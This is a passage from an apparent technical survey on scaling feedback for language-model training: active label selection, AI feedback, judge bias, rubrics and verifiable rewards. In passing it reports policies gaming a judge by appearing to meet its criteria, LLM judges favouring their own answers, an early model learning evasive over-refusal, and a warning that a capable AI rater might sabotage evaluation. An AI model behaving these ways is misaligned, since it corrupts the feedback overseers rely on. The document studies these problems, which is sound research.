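However, the tenfold saving is relative to offline training, which is an easy baseline to beat. Christiano and colleagues already collected labels throughout training in 2017, and Stiennon and colleagues retrained on fresh comparisons in 2020. The first 20,000 labels are also not a fair test of periodic training. Each round used 25,600 labels, so the periodic method was still in its first round and identical to the offline one.

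### The projected 1,000-fold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method, given a million labels, would match offline training on a billion. This would change the economics of human feedback, since at \$3 a label it would replace a \$3 billion purchase with a \$3 million one. They got the figure by fitting the same formula to both methods' results:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

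Here $w$ is the win rate, the average probability that the simulated annotator prefers the trained policy's answer to the original policy's, and $n$ is the number of labels. The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the formula gives a 50% win rate, and $b$ sets how fast the policy improves after that. The loss rate, $1-w$, follows a power law, so a tenfold increase in labels divides it by $10^b$.

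Two methods have the same win rate when $(n/a)^b$ is the same for both. Write $b_e$ for the exponent of the new method, which explores by choosing uncertain pairs, and $b_o$ for the offline exponent. The new method's 20,000 labels match 200,000 offline, and its million match a billion. Over that range, the new method's labels grow 50-fold and the offline labels 5,000-fold, so

$$b_e \ln 50 = b_o \ln 5{,}000, \qquad \frac{b_e}{b_o} = \frac{8.52}{3.91} \approx 2.2$$

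If the two methods' exponents were equal, the gain would stay tenfold. The projected gain grows only because the new method's loss rate falls with an exponent about 2.2 times as large, and small changes in that ratio change the projection a lot.

| Ratio of exponents | Offline labels needed to match one million | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71-fold |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500-fold |
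| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000-fold |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500-fold |

Exponents are hard to measure. The data exponent in the Chinchilla formula, for instance, rose by 28% when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it. An error of that relative size in the ratio would change the 1,000-fold figure to about 150-fold or 11,000-fold. The offline curve is the weaker evidence, because the projection extends it to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment.

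The word "gain" can also mislead. On a nearly flat curve, even a small improvement takes an enormous number of extra labels, so a moderately better method can look thousands of times more efficient. Suppose the new method reaches a 70% win rate with 20,000 labels, the offline method needs 200,000 to do the same, and the offline exponent is 0.1. With a million labels each, the new method would win 87% of the time and the offline method 74%. A laboratory would value those 13 points, but the 1,000-fold saving comes from comparing the new method's million labels with the billion that the offline method would need to match it, which nobody would really buy.

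The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levels off at, say, an 80% win rate, no number of offline labels would match the new method above that, and the ratio would be meaningless.

### Two fits that disagree

The formula implies something about how fast quality grows. If the gap between the two policies' scores on a prompt is $\Delta$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the odds of winning as $w/(1-w) = e^{\Delta}$. Substituting the fitted win rate gives

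$$\Delta = \ln\!\left(2\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{b} - 1\right) \approx b\,\ln\frac{n}{a} + \ln 2$$

once $n$ is well above $a$. A power law in the loss rate therefore means that the score gap grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, and each tenfold increase adds the same $2.3b$ points. Gaps differ between prompts, but allowing for this would only make the average gap larger, as long as most of the gaps are positive.

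Aouad and colleagues predict that the score gap grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is slower than $\log n$. The two forms are hard to tell apart within the range of either experiment. If both rise by the same amount between 20,000 and 200,000 labels, going from 200,000 to a million adds 0.70 times that amount under the logarithm and 0.64 times under its square root. Going from 200,000 to a billion adds 3.7 and 3.1 times that amount, respectively. The two forms keep separating beyond that, because a score gap that grows as $\sqrt{\log n}$ makes the loss rate fall more slowly than any power law.

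Both could be right about their own setting. Aouad and colleagues assume that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the responses' quality, which is true of offline training but not online training. In that case, Asghari and colleagues' formula would underestimate how many labels the offline method needs. The offline method would need several billion labels to match the new one, and the gain would exceed 1,000-fold.

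If the qualities of different responses are independent, as in Aouad and colleagues' model, the slower law holds however carefully researchers choose the pairs, because $n$ comparisons cover at most $2n$ responses. Faster growth requires labels on some responses to help the policy write better responses elsewhere. Reward models generalise in this way to some extent, but the projection assumes that they keep doing so up to a million labels.

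### One simulator for labels and results

The same Gemini-based simulator supplied the training labels and evaluated the results. The Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* points out that the whole study depends on this simulator for both, with no fresh human labels, and that nobody has measured the 1,000-fold figure directly.

Using the same simulator for training and evaluation favours methods that are good at learning which answers it rates highly. If it rates confident answers higher whether or not they are true, a policy can raise its win rate by learning to sound confident. *AlpacaFarm* found that consistent artificial labels can hide overoptimisation that appears with human labels. The offline policy learned from the same simulator, so the comparison is fair in that sense, but the more efficient learner would also learn the simulator's quirks more efficiently.

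The simulator also matches the method's assumptions. It gives every response one score and draws its choices from the Bradley–Terry model, so mistakes are independent and no minority of annotators has different tastes. With real annotators, some pairs will look uncertain because people disagree about them. The 100 networks should eventually learn that preferences on such a pair are close to evenly split, but only after the method has used labels on it and similar pairs.

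In the experiment's favour, the simulator learned from real human choices, and it is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, so its preferences were too complicated for the policy to copy easily. Some of the improvement looks real. On one sample problem about walking speeds, the offline policy made an algebra mistake and rejected all the answers offered, while the new method's policy worked out the right one. But the researchers chose that example to illustrate their gains.

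### Other tests of active selection

Other studies of choosing which comparisons to label give mixed results. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters, using labels from reward models and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Choosing pairs actively had no consistent advantage over choosing them at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. The researchers think a modern model's own responses are already varied enough for a random pair to be informative.

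Their method differed from DeepMind's in ways that could explain this. They used an online version of DPO without a separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues had also failed to get competitive results without one. The selection rule also differed. It picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, but then chose the response pairs with the widest gap in implied score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those pairs have the most predictable outcomes, so labeling them tends to reveal the least.

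Oh and colleagues also checked for losses of accuracy on standard tests, which a win rate can miss. With a weak reward model as judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting point while their accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points. Active selection seemed to help in the most fragile case, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on harmlessness with a safety reward model. Its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection, with huge variation between runs, but did not fall with active selection. DeepMind's headline results are all win rates, so a similar loss might not show up in them.

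*ActiveDPO* (2025) reports better results with a method that selected 50 comparisons at a time. It beat random selection on two language models and two tasks, as scored by a reward model trained on human preferences. Another active method in the same experiments did well on a Gemma model but worse than random selection on Llama 2. Active selection also hurt performance on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks in 2017, so requesting labels for uncertain cases doesn't guarantee a benefit.

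*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) is the closest follow-up to DeepMind's work. It uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide which prompts need an outside label. Each network in the ensemble selects the response it rates highest out of 20. If the selections are scattered, an outside judge labels a pair of responses. If they mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself, and that label trains only the policy, so that the ensemble isn't trained on its own predictions. The method also skips pairs that every network rates as nearly equal.

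With up to 30,000 outside labels, *AERO* had higher win rates than online DPO and two other active methods on models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Its lead over the next-best method was small on one model and clear on the other. This supports using disagreement within an ensemble to choose what to label. The experiments don't test the 1,000-fold projection or reproduce the tenfold gain, and a reward model again provided both the labels and the win-rate judgments.

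Nobody appears to have repeated DeepMind's experiment with people. The tenfold claim, at least, would not be expensive to check. Buying 20,000 labels online and 200,000 offline would cost about \$660,000 at \$3 each, and a separate group of annotators could compare the two policies. The online labelling would be awkward to organise, because annotators would have to finish each batch of 64 before the next policy update. But if 64 people worked at once and took two minutes over each pair, judging all 20,000 pairs would take only about ten hours.

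## Replacing human labels with computation

In many of the experiments described so far, a large model supplied the labels in place of people. This substitution is also a training method, called AI feedback. RLHF already uses a reward model to score responses during training, and AI feedback automates the labeling too.

### Principles in place of labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make an Anthropic model harmless without human labels for harm. They began with a model trained on human labels to be helpful, even to people with bad intentions. It answered a harmful request, such as one for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then gave it one of about ten written principles and asked it to criticise and rewrite its answer. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

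Next, the fine-tuned model produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picked the one that better fitted a principle. These AI labels were combined with human labels for helpfulness to train a reward model, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers preferred models trained on AI labels for harm to models trained on human labels, but Anthropic had collected the human labels before its goal changed. In that earlier project, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and the model had learned to refuse to discuss anything controversial. For the new evaluation, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Rewriting a principle is much quicker than buying a new dataset, which is a real advantage of the method, but the comparison doesn't show that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

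The principles contain very little information. Ten principles of 40 tokens each would hold at most 6,400 bits, or 800 bytes, at 16 bits per token. Anthropic's earlier dataset of 160,000 comparisons held about 32,000 bits at 0.2 bits per label. The principles can be short because the model has already learned from human writing what "harmful" and "racist" mean. Bai and colleagues admit that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc, and they recommend studying such a small number of bits carefully.

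*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels more directly. Policies trained on AI labels did about as well as those trained on human labels at summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. AI labels could improve a policy even when the labeller was the same model the policy started from. That model had no outside knowledge to add, so it was presumably better at choosing between two answers than at producing the better one on its first try. RLHF also relies on people being better at judging answers than at writing them.

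AI feedback has since spread well beyond training models to be harmless. Lambert describes how the methods that produced cheap preference labels were later used to evaluate models and score answers against written criteria. But people are still involved. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, says that a laboratory training entirely on AI ratings may still use people to train and evaluate the AI raters, "as is the case today". In 2026, OpenAI was still paying hundreds of contractors to judge answers to real ChatGPT prompts.

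AI feedback easily passes the supply test. A label takes some computation instead of two minutes of a person's reading, so it gets cheaper as chips do. AI feedback also does well on the computation test, because larger models judge better. In 438 test comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that larger language models came closer to the performance of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially if the language models reasoned before answering. Returns and the ceiling are harder to assess because they depend on where an AI's judgement differs from people's.

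### How AI judgement differs from people's

One benchmark in *Skywork-Reward-V2* contains 16,000 comparisons made by users of a public chatbot website. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agreed with the users 67.7% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed 67.3% of the time. In the studies of chatbot training described earlier, people agreed with one another 63% to 77% of the time. By this crude measure, a model given only instructions already matched a person's choices about as well as another person would, and newer models are probably better.

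However, the errors behind these percentages differ in kind. People's independent mistakes average out over many labels, but an AI judge that wrongly favours longer answers will tend to do so every time.

Some of this bias comes from people, since the judge learned partly from comparisons in which annotators had favoured long or agreeable answers, and some appears to come from the model itself. *ABC-Align* (2026) used a real AI labeller and found that the labeller's disagreements with people were mostly about style and were spread unevenly over the data.

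A judge model may also rate its own writing too favorably. *UDA* (2025) compared several models' ratings of their own answers with the ratings other judges gave them on the same benchmark. The difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated themselves lower than the other judges did. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines response style and post-training data as possible sources of this bias.

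Many earlier studies overstated how much LLM judges favour their own answers. A judge may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge still chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model, which a judge that was merely confused should choose just as often. With this control, only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

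The results for one family of models, Qwen2.5, on general chatbot requests show why the control matters.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's equally bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

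The larger judges made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but a larger share of those mistakes was real favouritism. This result comes from one model family on one test, and Roytburg and colleagues did not find that every large model behaves this way. The bias should also do less damage when both responses come from the policy being trained, because the judge isn't choosing between its own response and another model's. The judge could still favour whichever response sounds more like its own writing.

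### How many human labels are still needed

If an AI labeller is mostly right, a laboratory could save its human annotators for the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, both of which already had human labels.

GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They compared each label with the reward model's scores, kept the labels the scores supported most strongly, and reversed those the scores contradicted most strongly. Humans labelled doubtful pairs that fell just short of the threshold for automatic reversal. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the trusted AI labels and the human labels, counting each human label four times, and repeated the cycle.

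After several rounds, human labels covered 6% of the conversations and 7% of the summaries, or roughly 10,000 and 6,500 pairs. The reward model's accuracy was 89.6% on conversations and 88.0% on summaries, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o's labels alone. In a similar experiment that started from a smaller labeller, GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels left accuracy at about 75% on both datasets.

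Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often each policy beat its supervised starting point.

| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
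| All human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The experiment, in which 6% of the human labels appeared to do better than all of them, favours the method because the 6% had been cleaned. Xu and colleagues considered the original labels too noisy to serve as the truth, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. The "human" labels that corrected GPT-4o came from this cleaned set, so the 6% had already benefited from the other 94%, whereas a laboratory that bought 10,000 new labels would get noisy ones.

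The table also shows that policies trained only on GPT-4o's labels did nearly as well as policies trained on the uncleaned human labels, with gaps of 1.8 and 0.2 points. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' result.

#### Estimating the AI's bias

Another approach is to use a small human sample to measure how far the AI labels are off. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. It has AI labels $\hat z$ on a large pool of $N$ pairs, and both AI labels and human labels $z$ on a small set of $n$ pairs, where 1 means that the longer answer won. The simplest corrected estimate is

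$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(z_j-\hat z_j\big)$$

If the AI picks the longer answer 72% of the time, and people pick it 12 percentage points less often than the AI does on the small set, the estimate is 60%.

More computation can make the first sum as precise as needed, but the precision of the second depends on the number of human labels. With 1,000 human labels and an AI that disagrees with people on 15% of pairs, the estimate has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points from the human labels alone. The AI labels therefore reduce the human annotation needed for a given precision by about 40%. If the AI disagrees with people on 25% of pairs, this reduction almost disappears, although giving the AI labels less weight recovers some of it.

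Researchers now use human labels in related ways to correct the training itself. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that such a correction produces better policies than simply mixing human and AI labels. *ABC-Align* tests reward models with human labels on only 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs.

#### Forty million pairs from a small checked set

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the largest public experiment in combining human and language-model labels. Researchers at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million and trained reward models on them. Human annotators took part only in the first stage, which started with 80,000 pairs. They verified some of these, and language models verified the rest.

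The researchers then ran eight rounds of the same procedure. They trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. They searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the model got wrong and had several language models label them, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. This stage produced about a million pairs. For the tens of millions that remained, the researchers kept labels that matched the reward model's predictions and had language models relabel the others. As a further check, they used a second reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

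The researchers tested the value of curation on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million raw pairs did not improve the reward model over one trained on the starting set alone. With curation, scores kept rising as the data grew, and they rose most in the automatic stage. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding AI-curated data evidently can bring good gains, but in this case a human-checked core determined which pairs the automatic stage kept.

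Smaller tests on the first round isolated the human contribution. The average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points when people filtered the new pairs, but by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models alone filtered them.

A separate test varied the information and tools given to annotators. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had AI-written notes on what the user wanted and how to judge the case, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The human labels that helped most were therefore also the ones that used the most computation.

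The researchers say that fully automatic curation did not give satisfactory results, but that they couldn't afford to try it with the strongest reasoning models. That was in 2025, and the gap between human and automatic curation may have narrowed since.

### Judges that reason before scoring

An ordinary reward model scores a response in one pass, however hard the case is. A generative reward model writes out a judgement before giving its score, so a laboratory can let it write for longer or have it judge the same response several times.

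In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge to classify each question first. If the question involves mathematics, code or logic, the judge solves it and compares the two responses with its solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes weighted criteria and evaluates the responses against them.

One test question asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One chatbot gave a tidy list that included red or yellow skin lesions, which are not typical of the disease, and the other gave a longer, more accurate answer. A version of the RM-R1 judge that had skipped part of the training chose the list because it was clear and relevant. RM-R1 itself gave accuracy 40% of the weight and chose the more accurate answer.

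Averaged over three benchmarks, RM-R1 scored 73.9 with 7 billion parameters, 77.8 with 14 billion and 81.2 with 32 billion. The improvement from training also grew roughly linearly with model size, although three points are few for a scaling law. Scores also rose as the researchers raised the limit on the model's reasoning from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The same 32-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data to answer without reasoning, scored only 77.4.

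Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, increased the number of judgements instead. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own principles for each case, critiques the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. Its output varies between attempts, so the researchers could add up the scores from many of them. They also trained a second model to filter out the least reliable half of the judgements.

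| Judgements per case | Added scores | Added scores, less reliable half discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain came from the first eight judgements, as expected if repetition removes random errors but not shared ones. The gain also looks larger than it is because of its starting point. A single judgement scored 67.9 when the model chose its words with some randomness, but 69.9 when it always chose the most likely next word. Compared with the higher score, 32 judgements added 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the second model's help. Even so, on one benchmark, 32 judgements from this 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as one from a 671-billion-parameter model.

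Both projects still learned from existing labels. RM-R1 received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the recorded preference and −1 when it didn't, so its reasoning improved only in ways that helped it match the labels. The DeepSeek researchers needed labels to select good principles from the many plausible ones that a language model can produce. Principles that GPT-4o wrote for itself slightly lowered its accuracy on two sets of comparisons. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the correct verdict, its accuracy rose by about 1.5 points on each set.

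A more accurate judge may not train a better policy, either, as the creative-writing experiments described earlier showed.

### Rubrics and the return of hand-written rules

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write criteria of their own, but people can write them too. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a language model marks each response against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns such lists into a reward for reinforcement learning. With $c_j(x,y)$ equal to 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and with $w_j$ as the criterion's weight, the reward can be written as

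$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

RM-R1's weights for the medical question were accuracy 40, comprehensiveness 30, clarity 20 and helpfulness 10, so a response that is accurate and clear but nothing else earns 0.6. An automatic check for a right answer is a rubric with a single criterion.

Experts first wrote rubrics to evaluate models on open-ended and professional work. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), using them for training in fields without automatic checks is more recent. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one system that draws its criteria from web pages. It also cites work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones beat using either alone. Rubrics can help even when the right answer is known, by penalising faulty steps that happen to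 lead to it.

A rubric can be used to grade every later response to the same prompt, which spreads the cost of human judgement over many responses. A rubric that takes an expert two hours to write at \$90 an hour costs \$180, as much as 60 ordinary comparisons, which would cover at most 120 responses. Each new prompt still needs a new rubric, so rubrics greatly increase the supply of feedback but don't make it unlimited unless models write them too.

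On one view, a rubric is the kind of hand-coded knowledge that Sutton expected to plateau. An expert writes down the features of a good answer, much as chess masters listed the features of a good position for Deep Blue. If the policy finds a better approach that the rubric doesn't mention, it gets no reward for that approach. Engineers who want further progress must write more criteria.

The opposing view is that a principle is closer to the definition of checkmate. "Choose the less harmful answer" sets a goal and leaves the policy to learn how to reach it. Anthropic's 438 comparisons also suggest that larger language models apply the same principle more accurately, whereas Deep Blue's rule about rooks meant the same thing however fast the machine was.

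Depending on its wording, a criterion can state a goal, such as "The symptoms listed are correct", or prescribe a solution, such as "The answer lists at least ten symptoms", which would have rewarded the wrong chatbot in the sickle-cell example. Models mark long, specific rubrics more consistently, which pushes rubric writers towards prescribing solutions. Broad principles leave more room for discovery, but they also make the marks depend more on the judge's decisions and biases. In both cases the judge is a learned model that a policy can exploit by appearing to meet a criterion.

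### When people cannot judge alone

Some answers are too difficult or too long for an annotator to assess reliably. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people judge whether single sentences from the chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. They used 1,918 sentences, each with a reference verdict from high-quality human raters. The participants came from Prolific and had no particular skill in checking facts.

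The AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and reached a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They measured confidence as the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict. For the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower, they used people's majority verdict instead of the AI's.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy on the 280 doubtful ones |
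|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the doubtful ones | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

A single person was right 75.1% of the time, so the AI was the better rater overall. People still improved the result, because their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the doubtful sentences.

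The researchers tested nine versions of the help against no help, and only one clearly raised accuracy on the doubtful sentences. It showed people the search results and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, and individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow the AI, so they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong. Showing them two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, made no significant difference.

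The last row of the table probably overstates the benefit of evidence. The researchers collected those verdicts later, and people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some had more practice. In a final round, practised raters working without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the doubtful ones, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Dividing the work by confidence still helped, and the combined accuracy was 90.3%.

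This is encouraging evidence on the ceiling test, because ordinary raters and a fallible AI together did better than either alone. But the researchers could measure the improvement only because more careful people had already established which sentences were true. Where no person can establish the truth, a laboratory would have no verified answers for checking whether the AI's confidence is justified or its evidence is misleading. Jain and colleagues also warn that a more capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the process. They expect people to remain the better judges of what people want, since human preferences are right by definition on that question.

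## Comparison with rewards that a program can check

For some tasks a program can check whether an answer is right, so neither a person nor a model has to judge it. For example, somebody works out once that 360 has 24 positive divisors and stores that answer. The policy then writes 16 solutions to the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", and a program compares each final answer with 24, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the same training objective as RLHF, including the KL penalty, but with this 0 or 1 in place of the reward model's score. For a programming task, a test suite replaces the stored answer.

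Suppose the policy writes 16 solutions to a question and 4 are right. A common method scores each right solution 1 and each wrong one 0, then subtracts the group's average, here 0.25. The right solutions get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so the policy becomes more likely to reason as it did in the right ones. When the same question comes up again, the policy writes 16 new solutions and receives 16 new labels. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from them.

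*What Broke & Why* (2026) says the program scores an answer "instantly and for nearly free". Generating the answer can be expensive, since the policy may write thousands of tokens before there is anything to check. But computation gets cheaper, unlike the two minutes a person spends reading an answer.

Each label is crude because it shows whether a solution succeeded but not where it went wrong, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls such feedback "weak but scalable" and lists as an open problem when a pass or fail is enough and when training needs richer feedback.

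### Performance rises predictably, then levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) to study how extra computation affects performance. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems with known answers, and measured how often it solved problems from a separate set of 1,000. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps, with at least 768 attempts per step. Checking those attempts produced at least 5.7 million labels, or over a hundred for each known answer. The same number of human comparisons would cost \$17 million at \$3 each.

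The pass rate $R$ followed an S-shaped curve in the amount of computation $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain. $B$ sets how steep the curve is, and was about 2 for the best recipe. With that value, the policy has made 80% of its eventual gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

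The fitted ceiling was a pass rate of 0.61, plus or minus 0.02. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000, so this training passes the computation test in the sense that its results can be forecast. But it still saturates, and more sharply than pretraining does. This is evidence against the view that checked rewards will keep improving a model indefinitely while human feedback flattens.

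However, this plateau is for one model and one set of 52,000 problems, which the model repeats as computation increases. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling in other ways. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the final level. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning computation.

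Training against a reward model eventually lowers true quality, but in the stable runs with program-checked rewards, the pass rate on held-out problems climbed towards its ceiling and stayed there. Similarly, ByteDance's researchers found that test scores kept rising on their program-checked tasks but fell on others. The exception in Khatri and colleagues' experiments was training on small batches, where scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the pass rate on held-out problems was still improving.

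It's hard to tell early in a run whether a plateau is coming. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-shaped curve and a plain logarithm to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When the researchers extended the runs to almost twice the computation, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithm, while the run that also included programming problems levelled off. Forecasts for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

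#### The same question in two video games

Reinforcement learning has a longer history in games, where the score is a ready-made check. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the games Starpilot and Craftax, without a language model. Average scores rose too unevenly to forecast, so the researchers used imaginary matches instead, in which two agents play the same level separately and the higher score wins. They then converted the results to Elo ratings.

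Elo rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax with every tenfold increase in computation. An agent trained with ten times as much computation as another would therefore win roughly four in five matches against it. The forecast for runs with 100 times the computation used in the fit was about 80 points too high in both games. Elo could have been starting to level off, or the choice of network size could have been slightly wrong.

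Elo is a rescaled Bradley–Terry score, so a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of computation has the same shape that Asghari and colleagues' fit implies for comparison labels. The two kinds of signal differ less in the shape of their curves than in how hard it is to increase each one another tenfold. The largest Craftax run used 135 billion frames of play, which no group of annotators could have watched.

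Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law covers every environment. In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at one budget, worse at three times that budget, and better again at ten times. They suggest that agents that learned to enter a dungeon stopped fighting, so for a while they were replacing one skill with another and did not benefit from extra capacity.

### More attempts, more tasks or more environments

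He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separated three things that "more data" can mean for a model that works in steps with tools. For a coding agent, the environment is a software project with its tools and tests, a task is one bug to fix in it, and an attempt is one try at fixing that bug. The researchers increased each in turn. They defined the loss as minus the logarithm of the success rate and fitted

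$$L = L_\infty + K D^{-\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the number of environments, tasks or attempts per task and $L_\infty$ is a floor. The table gives the exponents for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a programming tool, along with what it cost to generate one more unit artificially.

| What increases | Exponent $\alpha$ | Cut in removable loss per tenfold increase | Cost per synthetic unit |
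|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 61% | \$4.10 |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% | \$0.18 |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 22% | \$0.02 |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject that He and colleagues tried. Adding tasks did almost nothing when the pool of environments was small.

These curves flatten as well. In a preliminary sweep, going from 256 to 512 environments raised success from 31.2% to 31.5%, and going from 8 to 32 attempts per task raised it from 30.6% to 31.2%. An exponent shouldn't be read as the size of a gain, because it gives the share of the removable loss that disappears with each increase, not the amount of loss that was removable. In the same sweep, for example, going from 2 to 16 attempts per task added 5.6 points, a larger gain than eightfold increases in environments or tasks produced.

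The more persuasive evidence for the ranking is a test that compared two ways of spending the same budget. He and colleagues used their formulas to divide the budget for a 14-billion-parameter model, larger than any used to fit the formulas, and forecast a success rate of 51.7%. The model achieved 51.3%. When nearly the whole budget went to attempts, which they describe as the dominant practice, it achieved 42.9%.

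This matters for the supply test because attempts are the part that computation alone can supply. The best returns came from new environments, especially new "worlds", the researchers' term for separate code repositories, apps or websites. With the total held at 64 environments, using variants of eight repositories instead of one raised success on unseen repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%. The number of real worlds the researchers could obtain, not their budget, limited this experiment. They used 11 repositories for software training and five sites for web training.

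Models can also generate environments, which worked better than generating attempts. Adding synthetic environments gave clearly worse results than using real data alone only when they outnumbered real ones by about nine to one, compared with 1.4 to one for synthetic attempts. He and colleagues attribute this to grounding, because a program runs every step of a synthetic environment and exposes many of its faults. They estimate that buying new environments remains the best use of money up to about \$40 each, but think a real repository with working tests plausibly costs more.

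### Results beyond what people could judge

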